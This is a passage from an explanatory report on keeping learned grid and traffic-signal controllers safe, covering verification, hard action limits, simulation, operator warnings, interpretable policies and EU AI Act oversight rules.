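The formula has one "max" term, so it has two cases. A policy network with two layers of 64 such units could have up to 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Verifiers can rule out many of them together, but as Marzari and colleagues note, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. They consider verification too slow to use during training. Designers also have to write the properties by hand, so a verifier checks only the ones they thought of. A proof about sensor readings also doesn't protect against a sensor that gives false ones.

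Marzari and colleagues instead try to reduce unsafe behaviour during training. Whenever the controller takes an unsafe action, their method stores the state, and some later training runs start from the stored states. They tested this on a simulated grid with six substations, where loading a line above 95% of its capacity counted as a violation. Across 50 runs per method, controllers trained this way averaged fewer violations and more reward than those trained normally. These averages don't prove that a controller will act safely in any particular state.

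### Hard limits on actions

Engineers can also make certain actions impossible, which is often much easier than proving that a network never chooses them. One extra rule would be enough for the faulty compressor controller. It would raise any output below 45 to 45 whenever the shortfall is 0.8 or more.

Traffic signals already work like this. *Learning an interpretable traffic signal control policy* counts eight phases at a standard four-way junction, each of which is one traffic movement. Of the 28 possible pairs of phases, only eight have paths that don't cross. The controller chooses among those eight and the system adds the yellow lights automatically, so no error in the policy can give crossing streams a green light together.

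Such a limit prevents only what its rule forbids. A controller restricted to the eight safe pairs could still keep traffic on a side street waiting for an hour, unless another rule sets a maximum wait. Limits on the plant's state are harder to guarantee. The engineer needs a model of the grid as well as a rule for the controller, because whether switching on a capacitor bank keeps every voltage above 0.95 depends on the grid.

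### Trying the action in a simulator

Before anyone carries out a recommended action, a simulator can calculate its likely effect. Suppose a controller recommends splitting a substation because line 25 is overloaded, and the attribution correctly gives line 25 the highest score. The simulation shows that the split would relieve line 25 but push its neighbour, line 24, from 90% to 104% of its limit. An operator who saw only the scores would not know about this new overload.

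In RTE's contest, controllers could simulate an action on the current state of the grid before choosing it. They could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions, as well as continuous adjustments to generators. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The winning controller used a neural network to estimate quickly how different actions would change the load on each line. It searched for sequences of up to four actions and ran the most promising ones through the simulator.

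The winner kept the grid running in 16 of 24 test weeks, and so did the runner-up, which simulated actions from a prepared list without planning ahead. Both were evidently far from reliable, and simulation can't remove all the risk. The controllers didn't know future demand, future generation or which line the opponent would disconnect next. In a real control room, false sensor readings are a further problem because the simulator starts from them.

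### Controllers that warn the operator

The contest also tested whether a controller can warn an operator that it is likely to fail. Each warning had to name one of three areas of the grid, and it was valid only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. Because people can't attend to constant alarms, each controller had an attention budget of at most 3 points. Each warning used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. Warnings made up 30% of a controller's total score.

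The winner sensibly warned only when it could find no sequence of actions to relieve an overload, rather than as soon as a line became overloaded. An operator can act on that information, which no attribution provides.

The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts (63%), and the runner-up before four of its eight (50%). With so few blackouts, the winner's true rate could be between about 24% and 91%. The winner's warnings for its other three blackouts came only 10 minutes ahead. Marot and colleagues note that such blackouts often came soon after the loss of a high-voltage line, so there may have been little time to give a better warning.

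The winner sent 0.63 warnings a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and gave useful notice of five blackouts. Some of the other warnings may have come at dangerous moments that the grid survived, so they weren't necessarily mistakes, but an operator would have had to look into all of them. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid warnings from the two controllers named the right area, while guessing would have got about three right. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither controller is trustworthy enough yet.

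A follow-up experiment added a simple warning rule to two other controllers, and all 24 simulated months ended in a blackout. At first, the rule issued a warning only when there was both a disconnected line and an overload. An improved version also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack.

| Controller | Valid warnings, simple rule | Valid warnings, with simulated line losses |
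|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Chooses actions by simulation | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Simulation improved the warnings, but the same rule worked less well for the more capable controller. A more capable controller handles the simple problems itself, so its remaining failures are harder to foresee. Developers will probably have to retest the warnings each time they improve a controller. The contest also didn't involve any operators. Its attention budget is a reasonable guess at how people respond to alarms, and a control-room study could test it.

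### Controllers that people can read

Engineers can install a controller simple enough to read instead of explaining a neural network after the fact. The main argument for this is that the controller is then its own explanation, so fidelity is not in doubt. They can also inspect all of it before it runs and correct the parts they don't like.

*Learning an interpretable traffic signal control policy* does this with a function g that scores each permitted pair of phases. The inputs include the number of stopped cars, how long they have waited and the speed of approaching cars. The controller picks the pair with the highest score. The function has to be monotone, which means that for each input sᵢ

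∂g/∂sᵢ ≥ 0 in every state, or ∂g/∂sᵢ ≤ 0 in every state

So if more stopped cars raise a pair's score in one state, they can't lower it in another.

In a simplified example from the paper, westbound traffic keeps its green light by 22.53 points to 19.31. The largest contribution, 11.04, comes from the speed of cars approaching in the westbound left-turn lane. The queue in the eastbound left-turn lane contributes 5.32. If engineers think that lane is too short to hold the queue, they can raise the queue's weight, and an increase of about 61% would change the light in this case. These contributions are an exact form of feature attribution because the controller adds up the same numbers to make its choice.

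In a simulation of a busy junction in Murray, Utah, using traffic counts from three days in 2019, the full version reduced delay by up to 19.4% compared with actuated control. A deep Q-network, the neural network version of Q-learning, did better. A slower search for the function's parameters came close to the network's performance, with up to 30% less delay than actuated control, but it took at least 600 simulated days to match actuated control. The function therefore seems to lose performance mostly because it is hard to train, and less because of its form.

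Readability has limits here too, because the function for this junction has 352 adjustable parameters and few people could predict its choice by reading them all. A function can also be monotone in each input and still behave unreasonably when the inputs change together. Suppose a pair gets 1 point for each stopped car and 0.1 for each second of average waiting time. One car that has waited 60 seconds gives 7 points. If a second car stops behind it, the average drops to 30 seconds and the score falls to 5, even though more people are waiting.

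Decision trees are the other common choice. Dai and colleagues report that the tree they extracted from a load-shedding controller performed better than the original network, and they suggest it could run on field equipment with little computing power. Dmitruka and Freivalds also extracted a tree that kept its grid running more often than the original network did, so a readable controller doesn't always perform worse.

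A tree is also easier to verify than a network. Each leaf gives one action for every state that passes the tests leading to it. To prove that a tree with 100 leaves never sheds load while every voltage is above 0.95, an engineer only has to check that no load-shedding leaf can be reached with such voltages.

Supporters of explaining networks afterwards can reply that these successes involve small problems. A tree that could choose any of the 70,000 switching actions in RTE's contest would need at least 70,000 leaves. Trees can also become harder to follow as the policy gets more complex. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) extracts trees that decide whether a battery charges, discharges or stays idle, and attributes the depth of one tree to the complexity of the policy it copies. Choosing a readable form also takes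 expertise. In the traffic study, two functions with a more generic form performed extremely badly.

This is a good argument for using networks on large problems, but a weaker one for relying on attribution to make them safe. If a tree or a monotone function performs about as well, as it may often do at a single junction, there is little reason to install a network and explain it afterwards. For a large grid, a network can propose actions while a simulator and hard limits check them. Attribution is then most useful during development, as when it exposed the errors in the building model.

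### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems and the deployers who use them. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, these systems include safety components used in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

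*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, systems meant solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation have no safety function. A voltage controller sold to reduce energy losses would not qualify by its purpose, but it might still do so if a malfunction could endanger people.

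The Commission's draft examples treat AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic. For electricity, they exclude demand forecasts and systems that warn the control centre of a likely outage. Anomaly detection in grids is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it only gives operators more information to check, and one control-room system could easily do both.

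This leaves it unclear whether a tool that recommends switching plans is high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even with a human operator involved. The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change. A learned controller that sheds load to prevent a blackout seems much more likely to count as high-risk.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but for infrastructure they now apply from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities, which run many traffic signals. A company that regularly retrains its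 controller would need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

Compressors, grinding rolls and other factory equipment usually fall outside the infrastructure category. If AI is a safety component of a machine, the 2026 regulation leaves the detailed requirements to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent rules to that law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

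The transparency rule on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to be clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and any foreseeable circumstances that could create a risk. A description of the system's ability to explain its output is required only "where applicable".

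The human oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people supervising the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the available tools, and to disregard or override it. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

Neither rule names feature attribution or any other method. A provider could reasonably include attributions among its interpretation tools, with instructions that say which baseline they use and what the scores mean. But a bar chart that operators mistake for a list of causes would hardly help them interpret the output correctly, and attributions could make over-reliance worse. Providers also need testing, simulation and verification to get the figures for accuracy and robustness and to identify the circumstances in which the controller fails,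 because attribution scores can't do either.

The EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but critical infrastructure is exempt, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. A customer who loses power when a controller sheds load therefore can't use this right to ask why.

The oversight rule is hardest to meet with fast controllers. An operator can switch off a load-shedding controller before a storm, but can't realistically override a decision that takes effect within seconds. The provider would therefore have to rely mainly on limits set in advance and on a safe fallback, such as the fixed load-shedding rule the controller replaced.
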